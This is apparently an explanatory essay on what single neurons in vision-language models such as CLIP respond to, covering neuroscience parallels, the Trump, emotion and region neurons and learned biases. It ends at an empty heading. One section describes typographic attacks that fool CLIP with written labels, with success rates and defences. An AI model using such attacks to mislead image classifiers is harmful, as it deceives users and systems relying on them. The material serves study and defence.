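# What individual neurons in vision-language models respond to: concepts, contexts or words

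## The question, the models and what counts as an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some of these models match pictures to captions, while others take a picture and a question and write a reply. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron produces a single number, its activation, for each input or for each position in the input, and it "fires" when that number is high. The inputs that make a neuron fire often have something in common that a person can name, so researchers give neurons labels such as "church" or "Canada".

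Such labels are easier to give than to check. A neuron that fires at photographs of churches might respond to the building itself, in any setting and any style of depiction. It might instead respond to European villages, which tend to have churches, or to the word "church" on a notice board in the photograph. It might also fire because the model is about to write "church" in its answer. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the neuron will respond to untested pictures.

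### Where the question comes from

Machine learning researchers took the question from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory, in eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a typical session the patient saw about 90 pictures. The electrodes picked up 993 units, about a third of them single cells and the rest small clusters. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, for her in a Catwoman costume (though not for other Catwomen) and for the letters of her name. Only 8 of the 132 units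 responded to both an individual and the matching name.

Even here the right label is open to dispute. One cluster fired for the Sydney Opera House and also for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The cluster responded to what the patient thought the building was, and conceivably to the name that came to mind. The best-known cell responded to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, which looks more like association than identity. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that one neuron stands for one thing. Some of their units responded to two people, and a half-hour session with a patient can test only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures.

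Later studies tested the effect of context directly. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, had nine patients learn short stories that placed the same person in different settings. Of 33 neurons that responded to a particular person or place, one changed its firing with the story. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons while patients compared pictures under questions such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". The picture affected 597 neurons and the question affected 200, with modest overlap. Only 50 responded to specific combinations of picture and question. So largely separate neurons seem to respond to concept and context in this part of the human brain. But the context in these experiments was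 a story or a task, whereas for an image model it is mostly the rest of the picture.

### Two kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training moves the vectors of each picture and its own caption closer together, and moves the vectors of all the mismatched pictures and captions in the batch further apart. The caption of a church photograph, for example, had to match that photograph better than it matched the more than thirty thousand others in the batch.

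CLIP learns to match images with captions and does not generate text. The OpenAI team first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly, and matching whole captions worked better. With this training, neurons may come to respond to anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption, such as a church, the Alpine village around it or the lettering on a sign. To build the dataset, the team searched for images whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Because the training images came with English words, it is harder to tell afterwards whether a neuron responds to a concept or to its name.

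Models such as LLaVA produce text. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called image patches, and computes a vector for each. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format of a language decoder. The decoder treats them as positions in its input, alongside the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question, and produces a reply one token at a time. *Can neurons speak?* (2026), which borrows this design to caption recordings of brain activity, lists LLaVA among the models that turn vectors from CLIP-type encoders into free-form descriptions. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) points out that many of these models use CLIP's own image encoders. A response that starts in CLIP can therefore reach a decoder.

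*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a model of this kind in which vision and language are unusually separate. The model captions images using an image encoder trained without text and a decoder, GPT-J, trained without images. A single linear layer connects them, and the decoder receives each image as 196 patches.

### What a neuron does

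The decoder is a transformer, which keeps a running vector x for every position in its input. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back. Attention moves information between positions, for instance from the image patches to the place where the next token of the reply will go. The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately and adds

m = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

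Here W_in holds one set of input weights for each neuron, and W_out holds one set of output weights. Multiplying neuron k's input weights by x gives a single number, which is large when x points in the direction of those weights. The function σ lets large positive values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, and the result is the neuron's activation, a_k. The neuron then adds a_k times its output weights to the running vector. In GPT-J, the running vector has 4,096 entries and each of the 28 layers has 16,384 feed-forward neurons, so a picture of 196 patches produces about 90 million activations before the model writes any text.

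After the last layer the model compares the running vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the resulting scores determine the probabilities of the next token. A neuron's direct effect on "church" is thus its activation multiplied by the match between its output weights and the vector for "church". If the activation is 2 and the match 0.5, the score rises by 1, and the odds of "church" against a token that the neuron leaves alone go up by a factor of about 2.7. (This ignores the model's final rescaling and everything that later layers do with the contribution.)

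The input weights decide when the neuron fires and the output weights decide what it adds, and nothing in the formula forces the two to agree. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the two sets of weights in 12 language models. Some neurons strengthen the direction they detect, others weaken it, and others write something related; a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Strengthening prevailed in the early and middle layers, with a drift towards weakening in the late ones. These models, Llama and Gemma among them, use a variant of the formula with a second set of input weights as a gate:

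a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is much like σ above, but the second factor can be negative, so the same neuron adds its output weights for some inputs and subtracts them for others.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained smaller language models without gates and found a stronger tendency for a neuron's output weights to point against whatever makes it fire. This was true of 83% of neurons in their largest model, which has 405 million parameters. Most neurons acted through later layers, and few changed the next-token scores directly. The results for early layers differ from Gerstner and Schütze's, perhaps because gates change the comparison. All of these models handle text only, but the decoder of a vision-language model is also a language model, so there is no good reason to assume that a neuron that fires at churches makes the word "church"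 more likely rather than less.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) brought the Halle Berry comparison to CLIP. The neurons it examined are in a convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, and that layer applies the same input weights at every position in the image. These neurons also have activations and affect the encoder's output, but that output is a vector for the whole image, so they have no next token to promote.

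### Three hypotheses and a church

The concept hypothesis holds that a neuron responds to a specific thing or property, such as a church, whatever its surroundings or form of depiction. The context hypothesis holds that it responds to the setting, topic, region or culture in which that thing tends to occur. The word hypothesis ties it to a word, and here the literature can mislead, because "word" has three senses:

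- a written word is visible inside the image, on a sign or a T-shirt;
- a prompt word stands in the text that the user supplies, as in "Is there a church in this picture?";
- an output word is one whose probability in the model's answer the neuron raises.

Words can reach CLIP's image encoder only as writing in the image. A neuron in a language decoder can be involved with words in the image, the prompt or the output, and if an experimenter's question names the object, the decoder has already been given the word. The term "multimodal neuron" is also ambiguous. Goh and colleagues use it for units in the image encoder that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Schwettmann and colleagues use it for decoder units that respond to part of an image and promote a related word in the caption.

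Suppose someone reports a "church" neuron. The table gives the expected result under each hypothesis. The context is a European village, and the pictures contain no lettering unless noted.

| Test | Concept: church | Context: European village | Written word "church" | Output word "church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a church | fires | fires if the village shows | silent | fires if the answer will name it |
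| Drawing of a church | fires | weak, unless the drawing includes a village | silent | fires if the answer will name it |
| The written word "church" | fires if the concept extends to its name | weak | fires | fires if the answer will quote it |
| Village square, no church | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| Mosque | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Output token "church" | up, if the neuron promotes what it detects | up a little, with "village" and "square" | no prediction | up |
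| Output token "Kirche" | up about as much as "church" | up a little, with other village words | no prediction | no change |

The photo of a church is close to useless as a test, because the neuron could fire under three of the four columns, and under the fourth too if there is a notice board in the shot. Yet a researcher who collects the images at which this neuron fires most will get photos of churches. The village square is a much better test. The mosque is too, but only if the researcher has said in advance which context is at stake. If the context is religion, the neuron should fire at the mosque and not at the square. Firing at the mosque would also fit a broader concept, "place of worship", so a third picture, such as a cemetery or a procession, would then be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

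To tell whether a neuron's output promotes the concept of a church or only the English word "church", we can check whether it also promotes "Kirche", the German word. In an English answer, the probability of "Kirche" is tiny whatever the neuron does, so the test needs a German prompt or a direct check of which tokens the neuron's output weights favour. Ablation (switching the neuron off) instead tests whether the model's answer depends on the neuron.

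### Neurons with more than one label

So far the example has assumed that one description fits the whole neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects the early evidence from image and language models, including a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. According to *What are polysemantic neurons*, the number of features that n neurons can represent rises from n, when each feature has its own neuron, to roughly the order of exp(C · n) when features can share neurons and overlap a little, where C depends on how much overlap is tolerable.

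The word "apparently" matters in that definition because a context neuron can look polysemantic. Steeples, cows and cobblestones seem unrelated until someone thinks of a village. Goh and colleagues describe how they resolved a similar ambiguity in an older image classifier, where one neuron fired at both cars and cats' heads. Headlights look a bit like cats' eyes, so the neuron might have detected a feature they share. The researchers generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible and got a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron responds to either. In CLIP, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The link seems to be spelling, and a response to the letters may have spread to the places and people they name, but Goh and colleagues could not rule out coincidence.

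One neuron can also fit different hypotheses at different activation strengths. CLIP's "morning" neuron fires weakly at pictures of breakfast. If the church neuron reaches 30 for churches and 5 for village squares, its hundred strongest images will show churches and support the concept hypothesis. But weak activations are much more common than strong ones, so a sample from the whole range could consist mostly of village squares and support the context hypothesis. Each description is correct for the activations it covers, so a label is incomplete unless it gives that range.

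## Images and written words that activate neurons in CLIP

Much of what researchers know about single neurons in CLIP comes from showing the model images and recording which ones activate each neuron. Later work followed the example of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. They focused on a mid-sized version, RN50x4, where that layer has about 2,560 neurons.

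### Ways of examining a neuron

The researchers' simplest method was to pass a large set of images through the encoder, record a neuron's activation for each one, and look at the images that activated it most. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man neuron this way. It fires for the comic-book hero, in costume or drawn, and also for spiders. The method's weakness is that natural photographs also contain whatever usually accompanies the object, which is why the church photograph was such a poor test.

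The team also made pictures to order. This technique, called feature visualisation, starts from an arbitrary image, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. With a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, the procedure tends to draw them all on top of one another or to settle on one. So Goh and colleagues added a term that pulls the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, buildings or text. The quantity to maximise becomes

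f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image, g(x) holds the activations of an earlier layer, and f turns those into the neuron's activation. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much each earlier activation affects the neuron. The weights w come from a small classifier trained to tell pictures of the theme from other pictures. The added term multiplies these three quantities entry by entry and sums the result, so it is large when the image contains things typical of the theme that also excite the neuron. With the theme set to faces, the images for the emotion neurons showed smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. Because the researchers chose the theme, these images show which faces activate a neuron most, but not that it responds more strongly to faces than to anything else.

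To test responses to written words, English words were rendered as pictures, one word per picture, and the words that activated each neuron most were listed. These pictures contain no objects or scenes, so any response to them must come from the lettering.

The most laborious method covers a neuron's whole range of activations. The team divided the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activations into equal intervals and searched through images until each interval contained a fixed number. Filling the outermost intervals took millions of images. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The resulting plot shows the share of images in each category at each level of activation. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots, so the categories depend largely on one person's judgement.

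Such a plot shows how reliably a high activation indicates a category, but not how many members of the category the neuron misses. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of a person, and 90 of them activate the neuron above a certain level, along with 10 pictures of other subjects. The plot will show 90% at that level even if the remaining 910 pictures of the person all produce activations near zero, where they are too few among millions of unrelated images to show up in the plot.

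Goh and colleagues inspected a sample of 50 CLIP neurons. They judged 76% of them interpretable (95% interval 64 to 88) and another 18% polysemantic with parts that they could name, and they could not explain the remaining 6%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and another person might have rejected some of the labels. A neuron counted as interpretable if someone found a description for it, whether or not that description could predict the neuron's response to new pictures.

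The CLIP neurons that researchers could interpret included ones that respond to people, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, colours, seasons and regions of the world. A few seem to respond to a particular number of copies of the same thing.

### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every version of CLIP. The training data date from 2019. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each person.

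The Trump neuron fires strongly for photographs of him in many settings, and for effigies and caricatures in many media. The team labelled about 650 images from across the neuron's range of activation. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, and neurons can reach values on this scale that would almost never occur in a normal distribution. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. An image can relate to him without showing him, but on this evidence a very high activation is a good sign that an image has to do with Trump in particular.

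The neuron also fires, though less strongly, for people who have worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. It responds to his political symbols too, including "Make America Great Again" hats and references to the border wall. To compare individuals, Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of 11 public figures, each "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded those without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. Since everyone is at a microphone, the microphone cannot explain the differences between them. Searching by person also finds pictures that the neuron barely responds to. Trump had the highest median, and the other responses roughly matched the researchers' own sense of how closely each person is associated with him.

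The neuron's strongest activations fit the concept hypothesis, which predicts a response to one person in any setting or medium. Its weaker activations look more like responses to context, since colleagues, slogans and headgear also produce them.

The slopes may not reflect association. Photographs of Pence at a microphone may include campaign signs or Trump in the background, and politicians in dark suits look alike. The search controlled for what the person was doing but not for the rest of the scene, so it cannot separate association from visual resemblance. The hats also have words on them, so the neuron may be responding to the text.

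The images that pushed the neuron furthest below zero included musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Because only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, the researchers also searched for "black rights" and "gay rights", took ten top images for each without looking at the activations, and found values of roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols had a larger effect. Rainbow flags and photographs of King came out at −4 or lower, while a picture of several teenagers raising their fists reached only about −2.5. These values are measured before the neuron's final step, which sets every negative value to zero, so later parts of the model receive the same zero for a rainbow flag as for any other image that leaves the neuron below the threshold. The negative values still reflect what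 the neuron's input weights have learned, and the pattern looks more like American political opposition than the absence of a face.

### Topics rather than concepts

Neuroscientists sometimes call cells like the Halle Berry cell "concept neurons". Goh and colleagues decided against the term because it "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They preferred to think of the neurons as a visual version of the topic features in word embeddings. Word embeddings represent each word by a vector and place words that occur in similar texts close together. A topic feature is active for many words that are close together. For example, "president", "rally" and "Pence" would all activate a Trump topic, though less than his name would.

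The word "topic" comes close to the context hypothesis, and the emotion neurons support that hypothesis. CLIP has dozens of them. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the written word "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!", "WTF" and surprised faces, even when most of the face is hidden. A "creative" neuron responds to art studios, where there may be no face at all. But the silly-expression neuron is much narrower and responds most strongly to peace signs and the pout known as "duckface", so "topic" describes some emotion neurons better than others.

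Another neuron, which the team labelled "mental illness", responds to different things at different activation strengths. Most of the images that activate it strongly contain text, including words such as "depression", "anxiety", "psychology" and "disorder", and insults such as "psycho". Sad or stressed faces, pictures of drugs and the names of negative emotions produce low to middling activations. Sporting events, exercise and concerts push its activation below zero. A label based on the strongest activations would be clinical, while one based on the middle range would be something like "unhappiness". Because most of the strongest images contain text, the written-word hypothesis is as plausible an explanation for this neuron's strongest activations as the concept hypothesis.

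### Letters and meanings

The Spider-Man neuron responds to images of spiders, the hero, and the written word "spider". By itself, the response to the word could mean either that the neuron responds to the word's meaning or that it has learned the shape of a few letters that often appear on comic-book covers.

Some CLIP neurons fire for written words that are related in meaning but have no string of letters in common. The neuron for the colour yellow fires for the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another neuron, which the team described as responding to "positivity", fires for "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and for "Congratulations", "Gratulieren", "Felicidades" and the Indonesian "Selamat". OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English, so CLIP presumably learned the foreign words from text the filter missed.

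Neurons in CLIP can respond to the meaning of words in the Latin alphabet, but the researchers could not find any case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Chinese, Japanese or Arabic writing instead activates the neuron for the matching region of the world, whatever the words mean. Like a style of architecture, the script only indicates where the picture comes from.

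Some neurons respond to letters alone. One responds to strings that end in "-ing", in various font sizes and even when the text is rotated. Its activation falls roughly with edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. Goh and colleagues suspected that such neurons help CLIP represent words that it cannot fully read.

The activations of the whole layer also reflect both spelling and meaning. The team took the layer's activations for a rendered word, subtracted the average over 10,000 English words and searched for the words with the most similar result. Without the subtraction, all words look alike because they are all black letters on white. The nearest neighbours of "France" were "French", "Francis" and "Paris", followed by several short French words and "Pairs", which is presumably there because it looks like "Paris". For "xbox", the list contained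 "Nintendo" and "Playstation" but also "Lightbox". CLIP also associates Islam with terrorism. One neuron fires for the written words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Over the whole layer, "Muslims" was the word most similar to "Terrorist" among those that do not contain "terror". Spelling doesn't explain this similarity, so it must come from the contexts in which these words appear in the training data.

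Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the two abilities separately, on the encoder as a whole. To test meaning, they used only the image encoder and checked whether it placed a photograph of, say, a playground closer to a picture of the word "playground" than to pictures of other class names. It did so for 15.6% of photographs among 365 kinds of scene and for 10.6% among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Chance is below 1% in both cases. To test spelling, they drew random strings of three to eight letters as images and had CLIP match each image to one of 20,000 strings. It chose correctly for 62% of nonsense strings and 76% of real words. Most of the nonsense strings were almost certainly not in CLIP's training data, so it can encode strings without having learned a meaning for them.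 The 14-point advantage for real words suggests that familiarity helps.

### Conjoined neurons

Goh and colleagues call neurons like the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip "conjoined". They also found one for actors and velociraptors, and another for Christmas and the word "ass". In each case the subjects have nothing in common except some letters. An angel neuron responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map, though most maps have no large lettering there.

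That last case best shows how a response could spread from letters to the things they name. In an ordinary topic neuron such as Trump's, the graded responses follow associations between things. In a conjoined neuron, a coincidence of spelling comes first, and the response then spreads to things associated with each meaning. If this is right, the written-word hypothesis can correctly explain how a neuron originated even if most of the images that activate it contain no writing.

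The team offered three possible reasons why such neurons might exist. They could be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The words might still be hard to tell apart under some conditions, such as when the type is very large. Or sharing a neuron might be an efficient way to pack many features into few units. But with thousands of neurons and tens of thousands of words, some pairs will match by chance. One could test this directly by showing the Philadelphia neuron words that share the letters but belong to neither subject, such as "philharmonic" or "philately". A response to these words would support the spelling explanation over a chance pairing of two topics.

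Later work found a similar confusion elsewhere in CLIP. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for images that CLIP matched confidently to the wrong label, and traced more than 220 kinds of failure to four sources: words with two meanings, compound nouns, text in the image and misleading visual cues. For example, CLIP matches the label "crane" to pictures of both the bird and the machine. The ambiguity here is in the label the user supplies, and the image encoder may well represent birds and machines separately. The overlap between Philadelphia and Philip is inside a single neuron of the image encoder and doesn't involve a label.

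### When writing overrides the picture

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read text in images. When the team found that CLIP was using this text to classify the images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with text. This method, called a typographic attack, needs only pen and paper. Goh and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's classification.

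The researchers measured how written words change CLIP's classifications by pasting the same text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For one photograph of a Chihuahua, CLIP's top label was originally "Chihuahua", at 17.5%, followed by other small dogs. With "pizza" written over the photograph, "pizza" rose to 83.7%, followed by "pretzel" at 2% and "Chihuahua" at 1.5%. The picture contained neither a pretzel nor the word "pretzel". The written word "pizza" seems to have activated related concepts too, as a feature for a topic would.

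The table gives results for four attacks on a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. Before the attacks, the classifier labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack counted as successful if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target.

| Text added | Target label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
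| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Neither "meow" nor "$$$" names the label it is meant to produce. The team found the piggy-bank attack by searching for neurons that react to text. The one they used, which OpenAI describes as a finance neuron, fires for piggy banks and for "$$$", "price" and "cheap". The "$$$" excited this neuron, which pushed the classifier towards "piggy bank", a label that depends on it.

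The problem persists in models newer than those Goh and colleagues studied. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26% on SCAM, a benchmark of photographs with misleading text.

These failures may show less about the neurons than they seem to, because the test forces a choice between labels. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of a fixed list of labels and converts the similarities into percentages. When an apple has a note reading "iPod" stuck to it, "apple" and "iPod" are both partly correct, but if the list has no entry for "an apple with a note on it", CLIP has to rank one above the other. The percentages also exaggerate the difference. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them, so if the image scores 0.28 with "iPod"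 and 0.24 with "apple", the odds are about 55 to 1 in favor of "iPod", although the two similarities are nearly the same. The image vector may therefore represent both the fruit and the note well.

There is good evidence that CLIP's image vector holds separable information about objects and written words. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that projects the 512-number vector onto a smaller space. The training brought a photograph close to the same photograph with a word written on it, and pushed it away from pictures of the word alone. They then collected 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels attached. CLIP named the right object in 49.4% of them without the projection and 77.2% with it. A projection cannot add information about the image, so the information needed to identify the object must already have been in the original vector. A second matrix, trained to do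 the opposite, kept the spelling in as few as 64 dimensions and lost almost all ability to recognise objects. On ordinary photographs, however, ignoring text reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%.

Changing only the labels also works, even though the image vector stays the same. One defence, Defense-Prefix, adds a learned token in front of each class name. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the accuracy of one large CLIP model on the same 180 photographs from 50.6% to 82.8%. Dreyer and colleagues found that even ordinary wording such as "an image of…" makes CLIP less likely to confuse lettering with objects.

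So the objection shows that writing doesn't erase the object from CLIP's representation, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP's neurons keep the two separate. The Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" before the image is compared with any labels. The vector can also contain information about the object that a given classifier doesn't use. The classifier in the table had its own trained weights, but "trash" still fooled it 19 times in 20 because its training photographs hadn't taught it to discount lettering.

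### Where CLIP reads

Most recent studies use versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Alongside the image patches, the encoder has one extra position, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. A word written in the corner of an image can affect that vector only through attention heads, which move information from the patches to the class token. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel.

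Hufe and colleagues examined where five CLIP models process written words. They wrote a wrong label on each image and trained two simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low for the first half, then climbed steeply and exceeded 99% by the end in every model. Attention layers increased both accuracies. Feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, tended to reduce both, which may mean that they compress the information added by the attention heads.

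To find the heads responsible, the team placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. They then switched off heads one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and selected those whose removal helped against attacks without lowering accuracy on normal images by more than about 1%. This selected between 4.5% and 10.1% of all heads, depending on the model, with 8 of 144 in the smallest. Switching them off raised accuracy on attacked photographs by as much as 31 points. It also lowered scores on a test of reading printed words by between 8 and 30 points, as expected if these heads carry information about lettering. The method is not obviously the best defence, since detecting text and blurring it worked better on the team's own test images, although blurring cannot show where in the model text is processed.

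One head in the smallest model illustrates how selective these heads are. It attended much more to images that contained text. On photographs described as text-free, its attention levels fell into two groups, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the higher group. Anyone relying on the dataset's description would have labeled those images "no text". Anyone who labels a neuron from its top images risks the same mistake.

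A small share of sparse features also respond to text in images. Sparse features are units learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity so that only a few units are active at once. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) selected features that were more active on images with added text, along with features that point in similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152 (about 1%). On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, suppressing these features raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. The original model's units were much harder to interpret, and the images that activated them most showed a jumble of subjects. This need not contradict the 76% that Goh and colleagues found, because they studied neurons in a convolutional layer, while these units are entries of the transformer's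 running vector. But the 76% figure should not be assumed to hold for newer encoders.

High attention to text shows where a head looks, but not what it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, raise this point against the earlier method, and they trained a separate set of sparse features for each head to see what it transmits. For every feature they scored each patch as

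A · (V − F)

where A is the attention that the patch receives, V is how strongly its content matches the feature, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it contributes more than average. If the high scores fall on lettering, the feature depends on text. In the late layers, the features of some heads were mostly of this kind, while in other heads they mostly responded to objects such as Siamese cats. Many heads lay in between, and Liu and colleagues left them unclassified.

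One of the text features fires for otherwise unrelated pictures containing words such as "Tamron" (a camera lens maker) and "Tabor", which share their first two letters and look similar. This feature seems to respond to a word's form regardless of its meaning, like the "-ing" neuron and unlike the neuron for yellow. The finding also fits the idea behind conjoined neurons, since a link between Philadelphia and Philip could begin in a unit that groups similar-looking words.

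The other measure that Liu and colleagues use has a weakness. They call a feature semantic if the images that excite it lie close together in CLIP's own image space, which assumes that this space reflects what images show and not what is written in them. Typographic attacks are evidence against that assumption, but the two measures agree closely in the late layers, which makes a serious error less likely.

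This work divides the written-word hypothesis in two, since a unit can respond to either the form of a word or its meaning. In the newer encoders, a few late attention heads carry much of the information about form. The experiments show that a unit depends on lettering but do not test whether it also fires for the thing the letters name, so it remains unclear whether these encoders have counterparts of the Spider-Man neuron.

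Text-reading heads don't carry all the information about written words that reaches a model that generates answers. An earlier paper by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, scored heads with random directions in place of trained features. Suppressing 15 heads in one large CLIP model raised object accuracy on a set of photographs with misleading text from 53.4% to 76.3% and cut the share of answers that followed the written word from 42.0% to 15.4%. Switching off text-reading heads in the image encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 produced average gains of only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points on questions about pictures with misleading text. These models pass the vectors of all the patches to the language decoder, so a patch with writing on it can deliver the word directly, without a head first moving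 it to a class token.

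## Region neurons in CLIP

A region neuron responds to many kinds of content associated with one part of the world. Goh and colleagues found such neurons in every version of CLIP they examined. These neurons fire for the names of countries and cities, local architecture, prominent public figures, distinctive clothing, wildlife, faces of the region's most common ethnicity and any local non-Latin script. Many also fire for their region on a world map, even an unlabeled one. The map responses seem strongest around distinctive coastlines, such as the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia and the Gulf of Guinea for Africa. A given neuron need not respond to all these kinds of content, and neurons for smaller places, such as New York, may not respond to a world map.

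The team's explanation is that identifying where a picture comes from helps a model match it with its caption, because the place affects what people write about it. For example, blizzards come up more often in connection with Canada, and Vegemite in connection with Australia.

### Context, or the concept of a place

This variety makes region neurons the strongest evidence from activations alone that a single CLIP neuron can respond to context. The Trump neuron is weaker evidence, because visual resemblance could explain its response to politicians such as Pence. Resemblance can't explain why a neuron responds to both a style of clothing and the shape of a coast. The written-word hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with a response to unlabelled maps. The common link between these images is that people mention the same places when they write about them.

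But a region is also a thing, and under the concept hypothesis a neuron can respond to a thing in any form of depiction. On this reading, a Canada neuron is the same kind of neuron as a church neuron. It responds to Canada's name, flag and outline on a map because they all depict Canada, and to a moose because a moose is a clue that the picture shows Canada.

The map responses fit this reading fairly well, since a map shows the region itself rather than things found there. Other responses fit it less well. The written word "hockey" strongly activates a Canada neuron, "volkswagen" a German one and "palm" an equatorial one, although none of these words names a place. When the researchers combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the combination responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that American white nationalists use as a symbol and that Russia allegedly promoted. Pepe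 doesn't indicate that a picture shows Russia, and the researchers suspected that Russians wouldn't see him as a symbol of their country either. They suspected that these neurons represent Russia as Americans understand it. The neurons therefore seem to respond to a topic, though the evidence comes from several of them combined.

Pictures whose topic and location differ would separate the two readings better. One example is a hockey match in Stockholm with Swedish flags all over the arena. If the Canada neuron responds to clues about where the picture was taken, the flags should lower its activation. If it responds to Canadian topics, the hockey should keep its activation up. Goh and colleagues report no such test, so I would not treat "region as topic" as settled against "region as place". Under either reading, the neuron doesn't detect a particular object, though a person looking at a few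 of its top images would most likely name one.

### How many neurons are regional

To estimate how common region neurons are, the team reused its pictures of single English words. For each neuron, they compared the five words that activated it most with a list of geographic words. The list contained the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the matching adjectives and words for inhabitants, and currencies. In RN50x4, all five words were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. In other versions of CLIP, the share ranged from 2% to 4%.

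The researchers knew that this rule was too strict, so they grouped neurons by how many of the five words were geographic and estimated what fraction of each group was regional. This gave a total of about 4%, or roughly 100 neurons in RN50x4. A looser definition gives as much as 8%, or roughly 200. Most of the difference comes from borderline cases, such as polysemantic neurons with one regional meaning.

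A count of place names misses neurons that respond most strongly to words that only imply a place, such as "hockey" and "volkswagen". It can also miss a neuron that responds mainly to landscapes, faces or a non-Latin script, since the test contained only English words.

The count can also include neurons that don't respond to regions. A hypothetical neuron for strings ending in "-land", similar to CLIP's "-ing" neuron, might have "Poland", "Finland", "Iceland", "Ireland" and "Maryland" as its top five and pass the strict rule. A hypothetical neuron for money could pass with "dollar", "peso", "euro", "rupee" and "yen", because currencies are on the list. The map test would exclude both. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 64 neurons are like these.

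### Scale and hierarchy

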